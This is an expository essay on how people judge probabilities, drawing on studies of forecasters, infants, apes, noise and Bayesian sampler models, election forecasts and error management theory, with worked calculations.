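Some professionals get plenty of chances to learn from surprises. Plous reports that weather forecasters, expert bridge players and bookmakers show little or no overconfidence in their own work. A forecaster who says there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow learns the result the next day, and makes hundreds of similar forecasts a year. Practice seems to matter, and not just the subject, because Brenner and colleagues list amateur bridge players' predictions among the cases where overconfidence occurs.

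The same list includes economists who forecast recessions and doctors who diagnose pneumonia. In Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's 1981 study, of the patients whom doctors thought almost 90% likely to have pneumonia, fewer than a fifth had it. Doctors get plenty of practice with coughing patients, but they rarely find out what was wrong with those who recover at home. They may also have leaned towards pneumonia because missing it does more harm than a needless X-ray. Economists do learn whether a recession came, but they see only a few in a career.

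None of these questions was chosen to mislead anyone, so trick questions can't explain the errors. Weather forecasters also have computer models and long records to guide them, so these results don't show by themselves that feedback makes the difference. Training experiments are more direct evidence. Plous describes one in which overconfident people became better calibrated after Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave them detailed feedback on 200 judgements.

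Forecasting tournaments test whether people can be well calibrated on questions that have no such routine. In one three-year competition, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of political and economic events around the world. Don Moore and colleagues analysed the results in 2017 and found overconfidence of only about 3 points, most of it in the forecasts people were surest of. A short training in probability reduced it further. The volunteers were hardly typical, since they had chosen to take part and knew that someone would score their answers. They were also estimating the chances of stated events, the kind of question on which people do best. Still, their overconfidence was small even though they were giving percentages for single events, about matters that no one's ancestors had to judge.

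## Learning from stated numbers and learning from events

Weather forecasters learn about rain by watching what follows their forecasts, whereas most participants in the experiments on Bayes's theorem read a paragraph about a disease or a city's cabs and answered once. Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga (2018), in *Experience and description*, distinguish these two ways of learning probabilities. People learn from description when somebody else summarises the events for them in words or numbers, and from experience when they deal with the events directly.

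Our distant ancestors had no written statistics, and Hertwig and colleagues call numerical statements of probability an invention of the Enlightenment. The important change may therefore be from learning through experience to learning from descriptions, not just from counts to percentages. Presenting a problem in natural frequencies would then restore only part of the original conditions, because a sentence about 95 healthy people is still a description.

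The distinction may also explain why psychologists changed their minds so quickly. In 1967, Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on intuitive statistics and concluded that "man gambles well". They thought probability theory was a good first approximation of how people draw inferences. Seven years later, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people rely on heuristics that sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors.

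### Chips from a bag

Some of the earlier optimism came from a task used by the psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues, which Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) describe in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*. Participants imagine two bags of 100 poker chips, one with 70 red and 30 blue chips and the other with 30 red and 70 blue. The experimenter picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws 12 chips from it one at a time, putting each one back. After each draw, participants give the probability that the chips are coming from the mostly red bag. After the last draw, they find out which bag it was, and the experimenter starts again with different bags.

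Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 70/30, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. Eight reds and four blues leave four extra reds, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Edwards found that people changed their estimates in the right direction and in an orderly way, but by too little. For example, someone might react to four extra reds as though there were only two, and estimate 84%. Psychologists call this conservatism. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, attributed it to the way people report their opinions.

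Kahneman and Tversky's problem about two decks of cards was a written version of this task. Their participants typically answered about two-thirds when the right answer, by Bayes's theorem, was over 99%. Edwards had found an error in the same direction, but he thought people were following the theorem too cautiously. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were not following it at all, because the answers matched the share of X's in the sample and ignored how many more X's than O's there were.

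Conservatism is harder to reconcile with base-rate neglect. A conservative person sticks too closely to her starting probability, which is the opposite of neglecting it. Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that random error could produce both patterns by pulling estimates towards the middle of the scale. It would lower an estimate that should be 97%, which looks like conservatism, and raise one that should be 2%, which looks like base-rate neglect. But a pull towards the middle cannot turn 2% into 95%, the most common answer at Harvard, so random error explains only part of the conflict.

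### How the experiments changed

Lejarraga and Hertwig suspected that a change of method explained much of the change of opinion. They classified 604 experiments, including 163 from Peterson and Beach's review and 30 from the four papers in which Kahneman and Tversky introduced their heuristics.

| | Experiments reviewed in 1967 | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave feedback | 56% | 0% |
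| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects, such as dice or chips | 66% | 3% |
| Asked about people | 3% | 78% |
| Median number of answers per participant | 77.5 | 3 |

Later researchers mostly followed Kahneman and Tversky's methods. In experiments on Bayesian reasoning after 1974, participants gave a median of seven answers and rarely had practice or feedback. Studies of the conjunction error, anchoring and the effects of wording were similar. Rewards don't explain the change in results, since 37% of the older experiments and 33% of Kahneman and Tversky's offered payment or another reward. The older experiments also tested broadly the same kinds of statistical judgement as theirs.

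The review shows that participants had far fewer chances to learn, but it can't show how much this affected their accuracy. Edwards plotted hundreds of answers from each person against Bayes's theorem, while Kahneman and Tversky reported one median answer for each group, so nobody can compare the error rates directly. Several features of the experiments also changed at once. Two of the tasks in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article let people learn from experience, including the list of famous names, which most people misjudged.

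The older experiments were not very natural either. Lejarraga and Hertwig acknowledge that people rarely draw poker chips from bags, and that modern life is full of written statistics. Each method therefore represents only some of the situations in which people judge probability.

Experiments that vary the method are better evidence. Lejarraga and Hertwig describe one from a review by Jonathan Koehler, in which people looked at photographs and guessed whether the person in each one supported seat belt use. Those who learned from feedback that 80% were supporters guessed "supporter" about 80% of the time, while those who had no feedback did so about half the time.

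Koehler also cites the 1981 study of doctors diagnosing pneumonia, because they had learned from their own patients that the disease was uncommon and relied heavily on that knowledge. Experience had taught them to use the base rate, but it had not made their stated probabilities accurate, since the same doctors were badly overconfident in their diagnoses.

### Infants

Infants can't read descriptions, so studying them tests what people can do with experience alone. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik asked why adults are so often bad at probability when babies and chimpanzees can be so good at it. In *A description–experience gap in statistical intuitions*, Schulze and Hertwig (2021) answer that researchers give adults descriptions but have to let infants and apes see the events.

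In an influential 2008 study, Fei Xu and Vashti Garcia showed eight-month-olds a covered box of red and white ping-pong balls. An experimenter drew five balls without looking, then uncovered the box. The infants looked longer when most of the drawn balls were one colour and most of those in the box were the other. Psychologists interpret longer looking as surprise. Surprise would be reasonable, because if nine in ten balls are red, the chance of drawing four reds and one white is 33%, while the chance of four whites and one red is about 1 in 2,200.

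However, an infant could pass this test by noticing whether the sample resembles the box, which is the heuristic Kahneman and Tversky blamed for adults' errors. To separate resemblance from probability, Stephanie Denison and Xu showed 11-month-olds that some of the balls were stuck inside the box. The infants ignored those balls when forming their expectations, even though the stuck balls still affected how much a sample resembled the whole box.

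The infants might also have been comparing the number of red balls rather than the proportion, since a box with a higher proportion of red balls usually has more of them too. Denison and Xu tested this in 2014 by drawing one lollipop from each of two jars and letting infants choose between them. The infants went by the proportion of their preferred colour in each jar, even when the other jar had more lollipops of that colour.

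The evidence from looking times is weaker than a short summary suggests. In *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, researchers showed 26 infants containers in which none, half or all of the 36 balls were red, but lost the data of seven who cried, fussed or lost interest. They also found that eye-tracking revealed more than total looking time. Schulze and Hertwig mention studies that did not find the same abilities in children aged three and four. Those children may have failed because they had to give an explicit answer, but researchers may also have inferred too much understanding from the infants' looking times.

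### Apes and monkeys

Experiments with animals usually have them choose between options, which makes their answers easier to interpret. In 2014, Hannes Rakoczy and colleagues showed great apes two transparent containers with different mixtures of a food they liked and one they liked less. An experimenter drew one item from each container, keeping both hidden, and the ape chose between them. The apes tended to choose the item from the container with the higher proportion of the food they preferred.

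An ape could often pick the container more likely to yield its favourite food just by choosing the one with more of that food, as *Probabilistic inference and Bayesian‐like estimation in animals* explains. Suppose one container has 20 grapes and 5 pieces of carrot, and the other has 50 grapes and 200 pieces of carrot. The chance of getting a grape is 80% from the first and 20% from the second, but an animal that compares only the numbers of grapes will choose the second. Researchers therefore use mixtures like these, in which number and proportion conflict. *Long-tailed macaques (Macaca fascicularis) can use simple heuristics* (Placì, Eckert and colleagues, 2018) reports that infants, apes and capuchin monkeys have all passed tests of proportion.

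Their own subjects, 11 long-tailed macaques, followed simpler rules across four experiments and failed to predict samples from proportions. But in another study, *Long-tailed macaques extract statistical information from repeated types of events*, the same species learned from repeated events and used this to make decisions. Seeing a population all at once and learning from a series of outcomes may therefore require different abilities, although both count as experience.

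Training can also help. *Are Tonkean macaques able to make intuitive statistical inferences?* describes two rhesus macaques that learned on a touchscreen to pick the set with the higher ratio of rewarded to unrewarded images. They then chose correctly among new ratios, with accuracy that depended on the ratios being compared. This approximate sense of proportion is useful for finding fruit, but it would not let an animal distinguish a 2% probability from a 4% one.

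Chimpanzees can also change their minds when they get new evidence. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave them clues about which of two boxes contained food. An experimenter might give a weak clue by shaking a box so that something rattled, or a strong one by showing what was inside (University of St Andrews, *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, 2025). After choosing a box, the chimpanzees received a clue about the other one. They switched when the new clue was stronger than the old one and kept their choice when it was weaker.

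An animal could do this by following the strongest clue it had received. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* describes a harder test. The chimpanzees heard something bouncing around in one box, which suggested food, and then saw the experimenter take out a stone. They immediately preferred the other box, so they evidently understood that the stone explained the noise. This is good evidence that apes weigh reasons for a belief. It doesn't show that they combine a base rate with the reliability of a clue, as the diagnosis problem requires, because the chimpanzees only had to judge which evidence was better.

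The basic tests with balls and food don't require this either. The mixture in the container is the main evidence an infant or ape has, and no personality sketch or positive test distracts from it. Schulze and Hertwig recognise that these tasks may measure simpler skills than the tasks adults fail, but reply that people of the same age do better on the same kind of problem when they learn from experience.

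### The same problem in both forms

In *Experiencing statistical information improves children's and adults' inferences*, Schulze and Hertwig (2022) gave conjunction and Bayesian problems to 100 children aged 8 to 11 and 100 adults. In one Bayesian problem, 40% of the people in a town have hurt their hands in the cold. Of those, 90% wear gloves, and so do 40% of people with healthy hands. Half the participants read these percentages and had to give the probability that someone wearing gloves has hurt hands. The others watched an experimenter turn over 25 cards, one for each person, and sort them into groups. Nine of the 15 people wearing gloves had hurt hands, so the correct answer was 60%.

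In a pilot study with ten children and ten adults, the researchers presented the same problems as counts with still pictures, without dealing any cards. The table shows the average share of correct answers or, for the conjunction problems, the average share of answers consistent with the conjunction rule.

| | Written probabilities | Cards dealt one by one | Counts with still pictures (pilot) |
|---|---|---|---|
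| Adults, Bayesian problems | 18% | 79% | 75% |
| Children, Bayesian problems | 3% | 53% | 50% |
| Adults, conjunction problems | 48% | 95% | 100% |
| Children, conjunction problems | 19% | 84% | 75% |

Children who saw the cards did much better than adults who read probabilities. But the card task differed in more than how people learned the information. After dealing the cards, the experimenter gave a written summary in natural frequencies, such as "9 wear gloves outside", and asked for the answer as a count. The cards also stayed on the table in their groups, so participants could count the ones they needed.

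The conjunction problems differed even more. In the written version, participants read about Tim, who loves sport, and ranked how likely he was to play football, play an instrument or do both. In the card version, they learned that of 20 boys like Tim, 12 played football, 3 played an instrument and 2 did both. They then estimated the numbers among 100 boys, which they could do by multiplying by five. The written version gave no figures, so the two groups had different information.

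The pilot results suggest that seeing the cards one at a time added little to the benefit of seeing counts in a picture. People did about as well with the still pictures as with the cards on every kind of problem. The comparison is rough, because the pilot was tiny and the researchers chose these four problems partly for how well people had done on them.

Lejarraga and Hertwig describe a similar experiment by Armstrong and Spaniol, who tested 80 younger and 80 older adults on medical screening. People who read the statistics made errors about five times as large as those of people who watched a slideshow of representative patients. The older adults also benefited from the slideshow. But the written statistics were probabilities, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from watching the cases and how much from receiving counts.

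Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer let people simulate several classic problems, including the two-hospitals problem, and see the outcomes. Schulze and Hertwig report that this greatly improved people's judgements, even among those who knew statistics. Someone who watches many simulated years at both hospitals can see that the smaller one has more days with over 60% boys, even without understanding why. This supports the idea that experience can replace calculation, though few people outside an experiment can observe thousands of simulated years.

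### When experience misleads

Most people learn from much smaller samples, and these often contain no rare events. If something happens 1 time in 20, about 60% of people who each observe 10 independent tries will never see it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The other 40% will see it at least once and may conclude that it happens 10% of the time or more. No sample of 10 can have the true rate of 5%, even though everyone has watched the events and counted them correctly.

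In choices between gambles, people who read that a prize or loss is rare tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn by trying the gambles tend to choose as if it were less likely. Dirk Wulff and colleagues combined many such experiments and found that the share of people choosing a risky option over a safe one differed by about 19 percentage points between the two ways of learning. Among people whose samples had missed a possible outcome, 89% chose the option that had paid more on average in their own sample, so they were using incomplete experience sensibly.

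This can make people ignore warnings. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of someone who has had unprotected sex many times without catching a disease before anyone warns her of the risk. Her safe encounters are weak evidence against a small risk. A person with no experience may instead react too strongly to the same warning. For rare dangers, a statistic from millions of cases is usually a better guide than one person's experience.

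Experience does not always eliminate base-rate neglect either. The psychologists Adam Goodie and Edmund Fantino studied this with matching tasks that involved no written statistics. Participants saw a coloured light, chose between two colours, and immediately found out whether they had won. Suppose that blue wins two-thirds of the time, whatever colour the light is, and that the light is blue half the time. Always choosing blue then wins 67% of the time, while always matching the light wins only 50%. Participants in such tasks matched the light too often, even after long experience with the results, and pigeons in similar tasks did better.

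Goodie and Fantino attributed the human error to habits people had learned before the experiment. People spend years matching things that look alike, which usually works. When the researchers replaced the coloured light with lines, which had no obvious connection to the colours, people used the base rates much better. The error therefore did not come from percentages or a lack of feedback, and people with less experience of matching might have avoided it.

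*Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* argues that many animal biases resemble human ones, and that the shared biases probably come from basic evolved mechanisms rather than human culture. Other animals don't read statistics, so written descriptions cannot be the original cause of any bias that people share with them.

### Practice, feedback or ancestral design

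People may do better with experience because it resembles the conditions in which human minds evolved, or because it gives them practice and feedback, which would help any mind that learns. Weather forecasters are evidence for the role of practice, because they become well calibrated at giving percentages for single days, a kind of judgement our ancestors never made. In the study by Pighin and colleagues, adults also improved at written Bayesian problems just by repeating them, without being told whether they were right.

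Infants are the best evidence that practice doesn't fully explain these abilities. An eight-month-old has had little time to learn about samples, and the experimenter doesn't reward her for the right expectation. Together with the results from apes, this makes it likely that people inherit a rough ability to compare proportions and to notice when a sample doesn't fit its source. It is much less clear that they inherit a way of combining base rates with unreliable evidence. The adults and children who did this successfully had written counts and sorted cards to help them, and Goodie and Fantino's participants, who had no such help, neglected base rates.

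Schulze and Hertwig leave open why people find descriptions difficult. People may not have evolved to handle symbols, but descriptions may also be ambiguous or leave out information that experience provides. To test whether the difficulty comes from evolution or from lack of practice, researchers could teach one group with percentages and another with cases seen one at a time, giving both the same amount of practice and feedback and no written counts. If only practice and feedback matter, the two groups should end up equally accurate. If human minds evolved to learn from events, the group that saw cases should learn faster and make fewer errors on new problems, provided it saw enough cases to include the rare events.

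## Estimates built from small, noisy and skewed samples

Even people who watch events for themselves may misremember them, recall only a few, or have seen an unusual selection. Some psychologists think the mind's rules for judging probability are sound and that these limits explain many errors, in ancestral conditions as well as modern ones.

### Misread memories

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that a person judges how often it snows by going through the days she remembers and counting the snowy ones. Each time she checks a day, there is a small probability, d, that she misreads it, taking a snowy day for a dry one or the reverse. Suppose that it snowed on 50 of 1,000 remembered days and that d is 0.1. On average she recognises 45 of the snowy days but also counts 95 of the other 950 as snowy. That makes 140, so she estimates 14% when the truth is 5%. If the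 true proportion is p,

average estimate = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

She is equally likely to misread either kind of day, but there are far more days without snow to misread. For something that happened on 95% of days, the same noise lowers the average estimate to 86%. The two kinds of mistake cancel out only for something that happened on 50% of days. Random error therefore consistently pulls estimates towards the middle, which resembles the conservatism Edwards found with poker chips.

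The formula also predicts that when people judge n non-overlapping parts of an event separately, their estimates will add up to (n − 1)d more than their estimate for the whole. With d at 0.1, four separate estimates should exceed the estimate for the whole by 30 percentage points. When the parts cover every possibility, the total should exceed 100% by (n − 2)d, a result that *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* derives for a related theory. Two such estimates should therefore add up to 100% on average, because one is too high by as much as the other is too low. Consistent with this, earlier experiments had found that totals grew with the number of parts and that pairs added up to about 100%.

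### Four estimates that should cancel out

Costello and Watts also found a combination of estimates in which the noise should disappear. If you add the number of cloudy days to the number of cold days, you count the days that were both twice. The total therefore equals the number of days that were cloudy or cold plus the number that were both, and in probabilities

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

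Noise multiplies each of these four probabilities by (1 − 2d) and adds d. Two of the d's are added and two are subtracted, so they cancel, leaving (1 − 2d) × 0. This combination of a person's estimates should therefore average zero, however bad her memory is.

In the first test, 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather conditions in Ireland. In 49% of cases they rated two conditions together as more likely than one of them, and in 51% they rated "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone. Yet the combination averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. About half of the participants gave probabilities for a random day, and the others said how many of 100 days would have the weather in question. Error rates were nearly the same for both formats. Asking for counts had greatly reduced the conjunction error in the Linda problem, but there people usually saw the two groups side by side. Here the questions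 came in random order, so nothing drew attention to one group being inside another.

The second test, with 66 people and nine pairs, was less tidy. The combination averaged −3.90. With 594 values that varied this much, chance would usually put the average within about 2 points of zero, or somewhat more because each person supplied nine of the values. Costello and Watts pooled the combination with another that should also equal zero, which averaged 3.82, and reported an overall average of −0.01. That figure is close to zero because the two averages offset each other, so it is weaker support for the model than two averages near zero would be. They later revised the model, as Zhu and colleagues explain, to allow more noise in judgements about combined events than in judgements about single events. Under the revised model, the combination of four estimates should come out slightly below zero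 whenever P(A) and P(B) add up to less than 100%.

A simple averaging rule can produce this cancellation, although Costello and Watts argue that heuristics could hardly do so because the biases in four separate judgements would have to be precisely matched. Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues had proposed that people judge "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities with more weight on the lower one, and "A or B" by averaging them with more weight on the higher one. Someone who thinks that 70% of days are cloudy and 40% are cold, and who uses weights of two to one in both cases, would give 50% to "cloudy and cold", which is a conjunction error, and 60% to "cloudy or cold". Her answers still cancel exactly, since 70 + 40 − 50 − 60 = 0.

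There are better reasons to doubt the averaging theory. Without noise, it predicts a conjunction error for every pair of events that are not equally likely, but for many pairs people rarely make one. Costello and Watts also report that people with noisier answers made more conjunction errors (a correlation of 0.57), whereas the averaging theory predicts fewer. This second finding is weaker than it looks, because they measured each person's noise from six sums of that person's estimates, and four of the sums included the estimate for "A and B". Anyone who set that estimate too high would get a high noise score and also make many conjunction errors.

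### A deliberate correction

The Bayesian sampler, which Zhu and colleagues proposed, makes nearly the same predictions without any misreading. A person recalls or imagines N cases, counts the S cases in which the event happened, and reports

estimate = (S + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

The number β represents a general expectation about probabilities, and works as though she had seen β extra cases with the event and β without it. Suppose she remembers one throw at a fairground coconut stall, and it hit. The plain proportion is 100%, but with β at 1 she says 67%. Over many such judgements, her average estimate is the same as in Costello and Watts's formula, with

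d = β ÷ (N + 2β)

With eight remembered cases and a β of 1, d is 0.1, so 5% again becomes 14% on average. The shrinkage is a side effect of bad memory in the noise model, but it improves accuracy in the Bayesian sampler. Someone who can recall only eight winter days, none of them snowy, shouldn't conclude that it never snows.

This makes the mind look sensible, though not ideal. Using the same β for every question implies inconsistent expectations, since one cannot consistently begin with no idea about "cold", "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy". Zhu and colleagues point out that a consistent set of expectations would be nearly as easy to use and would make people's estimates coherent on average. The average incoherence therefore comes from applying one correction to every question, not from small samples alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people do this because real questions seldom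 make clear what counts as a single event and what counts as a combination.

The two models differ in how they treat conditional probabilities, such as the chance that it is icy if it is frosty. In the noise model, a person checks each remembered day for both frost and ice, and may misread either. In the Bayesian sampler, she recalls only frosty days and shrinks the result as usual. Suppose that 10% of days are frosty, 10% are icy, and 80% of frosty days are icy. With d at 0.1, the sampler predicts that she will put the chance of ice at 18% if asked directly. But her estimates of the chance of ice on frosty days, the chance of ice on frostless days and the chance of frost together imply a figure of 23%. The noise model predicts that the two figures will be equal on average.

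Zhu and colleagues tested this on 59 students, using "icy" and "frosty" as a rare pair and "normal" and "typical" as a common one. Seven of eight such comparisons differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicted. The sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 students, while the noise model best fit those of 18. In a second experiment, which used more loosely related kinds of weather, the sampler did best for 52 of 84 students. When the researchers compared the models on each separate answer, the sampler did better if people were drawing 17 cases or fewer, but in the second experiment the noise model did better once the researchers allowed for 24 or more.

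Both models assume that a person draws each case independently of the last. But people who list animals tend to name similar ones in succession, and where they start can affect the result. *The samplr package* mentions that people give lower estimates when a question includes unlikely examples than when it includes likely ones. Shrinkage cannot explain this difference, but it makes sense if the unlikely examples start people's search far from the likely ones. *Noise in Cognition* describes a broader theory in which samples where each case depends on the last also produce people's ranges, confidence and response times.

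### A harder test

Weather is familiar and rarely provokes strong feelings. In *Bridging the gap between subjective probability and probability judgments*, Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) instead questioned 1,162 people about the 2020 American presidential election shortly before it took place. Each person answered 78 questions about whether Biden or Trump would win particular states, alone and in combination. Of the judgements about two results together, 59.4% were higher than the judgement about at least one of the two alone.

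The combination of four estimates was again consistent with zero, but in 72% of cases two probabilities that should have added up to 100% came to more. Neither the noise model nor the Bayesian sampler can produce this on average. Both results would follow if people's estimates were all too high by the same amount, because the excess cancels when two estimates are subtracted from two others but doubles when two are added. The zero that Costello and Watts found is therefore weaker evidence for their theory than it first seemed. The wording may have contributed to the high estimates. People judged "Biden wins Ohio" and "Trump wins Ohio" rather than whether Biden would win or fail to win, and each candidate's name may have brought to mind reasons why he would win.

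*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reanalysed the answers of 553 of these people. For any two states there are four possible combinations of winners, and their probabilities should total 100%. On average, people's totals were off by 125 points. Misreading can hardly explain an error this large, because even someone whose memory was pure noise (d = 0.5) would give each combination 50% on average, for a total of 200%, which is off by only 100 points. If a noisy memory caused both conjunction errors and errors about "A or B", one would also expect people who made larger errors of one kind to make larger errors of the other, but the correlation was only 0.03.

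Huang and colleagues prefer a theory that uses the mathematics of quantum physics. In this theory, considering one question can change the answer to the next, and a noisy process turns beliefs into ratings. Imannezhad and colleagues report that it predicted the election answers better than the Bayesian sampler did. It is also more flexible and, unlike the sampler, does not assume that people's underlying beliefs follow the ordinary rules of probability.

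### When a large majority makes the error

The simple noise model also does not easily explain the Linda results. If feminist bank tellers seem almost as common as bank tellers among women like Linda, the two estimates will vary around nearly the same average, and the one for feminist bank tellers will be higher about half the time. The model cannot produce a higher rate than that, yet 85% of students chose the feminist bank teller statement even when they saw only the two statements. Costello and Watts reply that such high rates come from confusing features of the experiment, and that better-controlled studies usually find 50% or less.

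Their revised model can produce error rates above 50%, because extra noise pulls the estimate for the combination harder towards the middle. Suppose someone thinks that 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers and 4% are feminist bank tellers. If the noise level d is 0.1 for the first and 0.12 for the second, the average estimates are 14% and 15%. A gap that small would mislead a large majority only if people's estimates hardly varied. Raising the second d to 0.2 gives an average of 22%, which makes the gap large enough. But then the error should also appear when people know only that Linda is a 31-year-old woman. Even if they think just 1% of such women are feminist bank tellers, their average estimate would be 21%, well above the 14% for bank tellers. In fact, almost no one in that version rates the combination as more likely than bank teller alone. Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy probability,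 the conjunction fallacy, and rationality*, likewise argue that experiments on the conjunction error count against the noise model.

Choosing between two statements should also be the easiest case for a person who samples. She could recall one set of women and count both groups in it, and she would never find more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw a fresh sample for each statement, and perhaps a larger one when they have to give a number. That might explain why choices produce more errors than estimates do, but they offer it only as a conjecture. Resemblance explains the effect of Linda's description more directly, and noise may cause many of the errors about pairs like "cloudy and cold", where there is little for either statement to resemble.

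### Predictions about everyday life

If people remember events roughly as they happen, they should predict familiar things well. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 students, in two groups, questions such as how long an 18-year-old man will live, or how much a film that has taken $10 million will take in total. They compared the students' answers with predictions calculated from Bayes's theorem, using real records as the base rates.

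The right way to predict a total from the amount so far depends on the subject. Most lifespans fall fairly close to 75 years, so 75 is a sensible prediction for a man of 18 or 39, while a man of 96 probably has only a little longer to live. Film takings have no typical size, since most films earn modest sums and a few earn enormous ones. The best prediction is about one and a half times what a film has earned so far, so a film that has taken $40 million should reach about $60 million. This rule doesn't work for lifespans, because it would predict that a girl of 10 will die at 15.

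The students' median predictions were indistinguishable from the best ones for lifespans, film takings, film lengths, poem lengths and congressional terms, and close for the baking times of cakes. Their predictions for the reigns of pharaohs were too high, but about right for anyone who believed that a typical reign lasted 30 years. Another 35 students put it at 30 years, about twice the true figure. The students were asked about single events and weren't given a base rate, but they evidently used one anyway.

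However, a group's median answer can be more accurate than its members' own answers. Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadjar Homaei made this objection in 2008, showing that the same medians would appear if each student remembered only two cases and used a simple rule to predict from them. One student might think of a grandfather who died at 62 and another of one who died at 88, and their errors would balance out. The spread of the students' answers also fitted this account better than the idea that everyone knew the true distribution.

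Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish answered in 2009 with an experiment on individuals. They repeatedly used each person's prediction to set that person's next question, so that the answers gradually revealed the person's beliefs about the whole range of cases. The results did not fit the idea that each person remembers only two or three cases. Individuals do seem to know a good deal about how such quantities vary, though the original medians could not have shown this.

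### The news and the people one knows

Remembering more cases reduces errors from small samples, but it doesn't correct for unrepresentative cases. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, use the term "wicked" for environments where feedback is incomplete, delayed or distorted in ways that mislead people who learn from it. News may have made the modern environment wicked in this sense, because people now hear mostly about deaths that editors choose to report instead of deaths among their neighbours.

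The best-known evidence comes from a 1978 study in which Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how many people died each year from 41 causes. They told some participants that motor accidents killed about 50,000 and asked them to estimate the rest. Participants overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, as they would if their estimates shrank towards the middle. They also seemed to overestimate dramatic causes. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, though disease killed about 15 times as many, and most thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many. Barbara Combs and Slovic then examined two newspapers and found over three times as many articles about fatal accidents as about deaths from disease.

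This shows only that coverage and beliefs are skewed in the same direction, although it looks like a clear case of mismatch. In 2005 Ralph Hertwig, Thorsten Pachur and Stephanie Kurzenhäuser tested several mechanisms by asking people which of two risks killed more people. Two mechanisms predicted the answers about equally well. In one, people count the cases they can recall among family, friends and acquaintances. In the other, they have a rough sense of how common each risk is, shrunk towards the average. In 2012 Pachur, Hertwig and Florian Steinmann compared deaths in people's own circles with deaths they had come across in the media. Personal cases predicted the judgements best, and media cases hardly mattered.

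In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur reanalysed the 1978 data together with later studies. The newspapers had given too much space to dramatic deaths, but he found no reliable tendency for people to overestimate dramatic causes and underestimate undramatic ones. The famous examples of this pattern are real, but they come from a list of 41 causes on which people erred in both directions.

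If people mostly rely on their own acquaintances, the news has not replaced the older kind of sample, at least for judging how common different causes of death are. The participants in the 2012 study were students, however, and fear of crime may work differently. Even without news, people would not judge rare dangers accurately, because small samples usually miss them. If a cause kills 1 person in 100,000 each year, someone who knows 200 people would see such a death among them about once in 500 years.

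### Overestimated minorities

Skewed samples also seem an obvious explanation for people's mistakes about the size of social groups. In a 2022 YouGov poll, Americans estimated on average that 27% of the population was Muslim, when the true figure was about 1%, and that 41% was black, when it was about 12%. Commentators often blame such errors on media coverage, prejudice or a sense of threat.

Brian Guay, Tyler Marghetis, Cara Wong and David Landy proposed a simpler explanation in 2025. They collected about 100,000 estimates from 22 countries and found that people overestimate small groups and underestimate large ones, whatever the group is. People make the same errors when they estimate the share of Americans who have a passport or own a washing machine, groups that are not seen as a threat and are seldom in the news. The researchers think that people who are unsure of a proportion move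 their estimate towards what they expect of proportions in general. This explanation accounted for the errors much better than theories about particular groups did.

Costello and Watts's formula gives a rough idea of how much a single rule can explain. To turn 1% into 27%, d has to be about 0.27, a great deal of noise. The same d turns 88%, the actual share of people who own a car, into 68%, close to the 66% that Americans estimated in the YouGov poll. For the share of black Americans, it predicts 32%, but respondents estimated 41%. Something more specific to that group may account for the other 9 points, or this version of the formula may be too crude. Guay and colleagues used a different curve, which bends most sharply near 0% and 100%.

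A person who estimates that 27% of the population is Muslim may therefore just be very unsure, with no inflated picture of Muslims in particular. She would do better in a small community where she met everyone and could count. But if she had to guess the make-up of the next valley from a few visits, her estimates should also shrink towards the middle.

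## Unequal costs of error

A false belief can be useful if it helps people avoid dangerous mistakes, even if they make more harmless ones. In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed that natural selection has given people biases of this kind wherever overlooking something consistently did more harm than imagining it. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares this to a smoke alarm. Manufacturers make alarms so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off, because a less sensitive one might miss a real fire.

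### When a small risk is worth acting on

Suppose you see something long and thin in the grass and have to decide whether to walk round it. Walking round a stick is a false alarm, which costs F. Stepping on a snake is a miss, which costs M. Each cost is how much worse off you are than if you had chosen correctly. If p is the probability that the thing is a snake, walking round it costs (1 − p) × F on average, and going straight on costs p × M. You should therefore walk round it when

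p > F ÷ (F + M)

If missing a snake is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to walk round any shape with more than a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of being a snake. Suppose six out of 100 shapes are snakes. Someone who walks round all of them makes 94 errors, all false alarms. Someone who walks round none makes only six errors, but together these are as bad as 114 false alarms.

The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally harmful, and falls to 20% when a miss is only four times as harmful as a false alarm. McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that even a modest difference in harm can therefore change behaviour a great deal.

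*The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) expresses the threshold as the strength of evidence an animal should require before fleeing. In its example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the animal should flee even from a shape that a stick is five times as likely as a snake to produce, although the chance of a snake is only about 2%.

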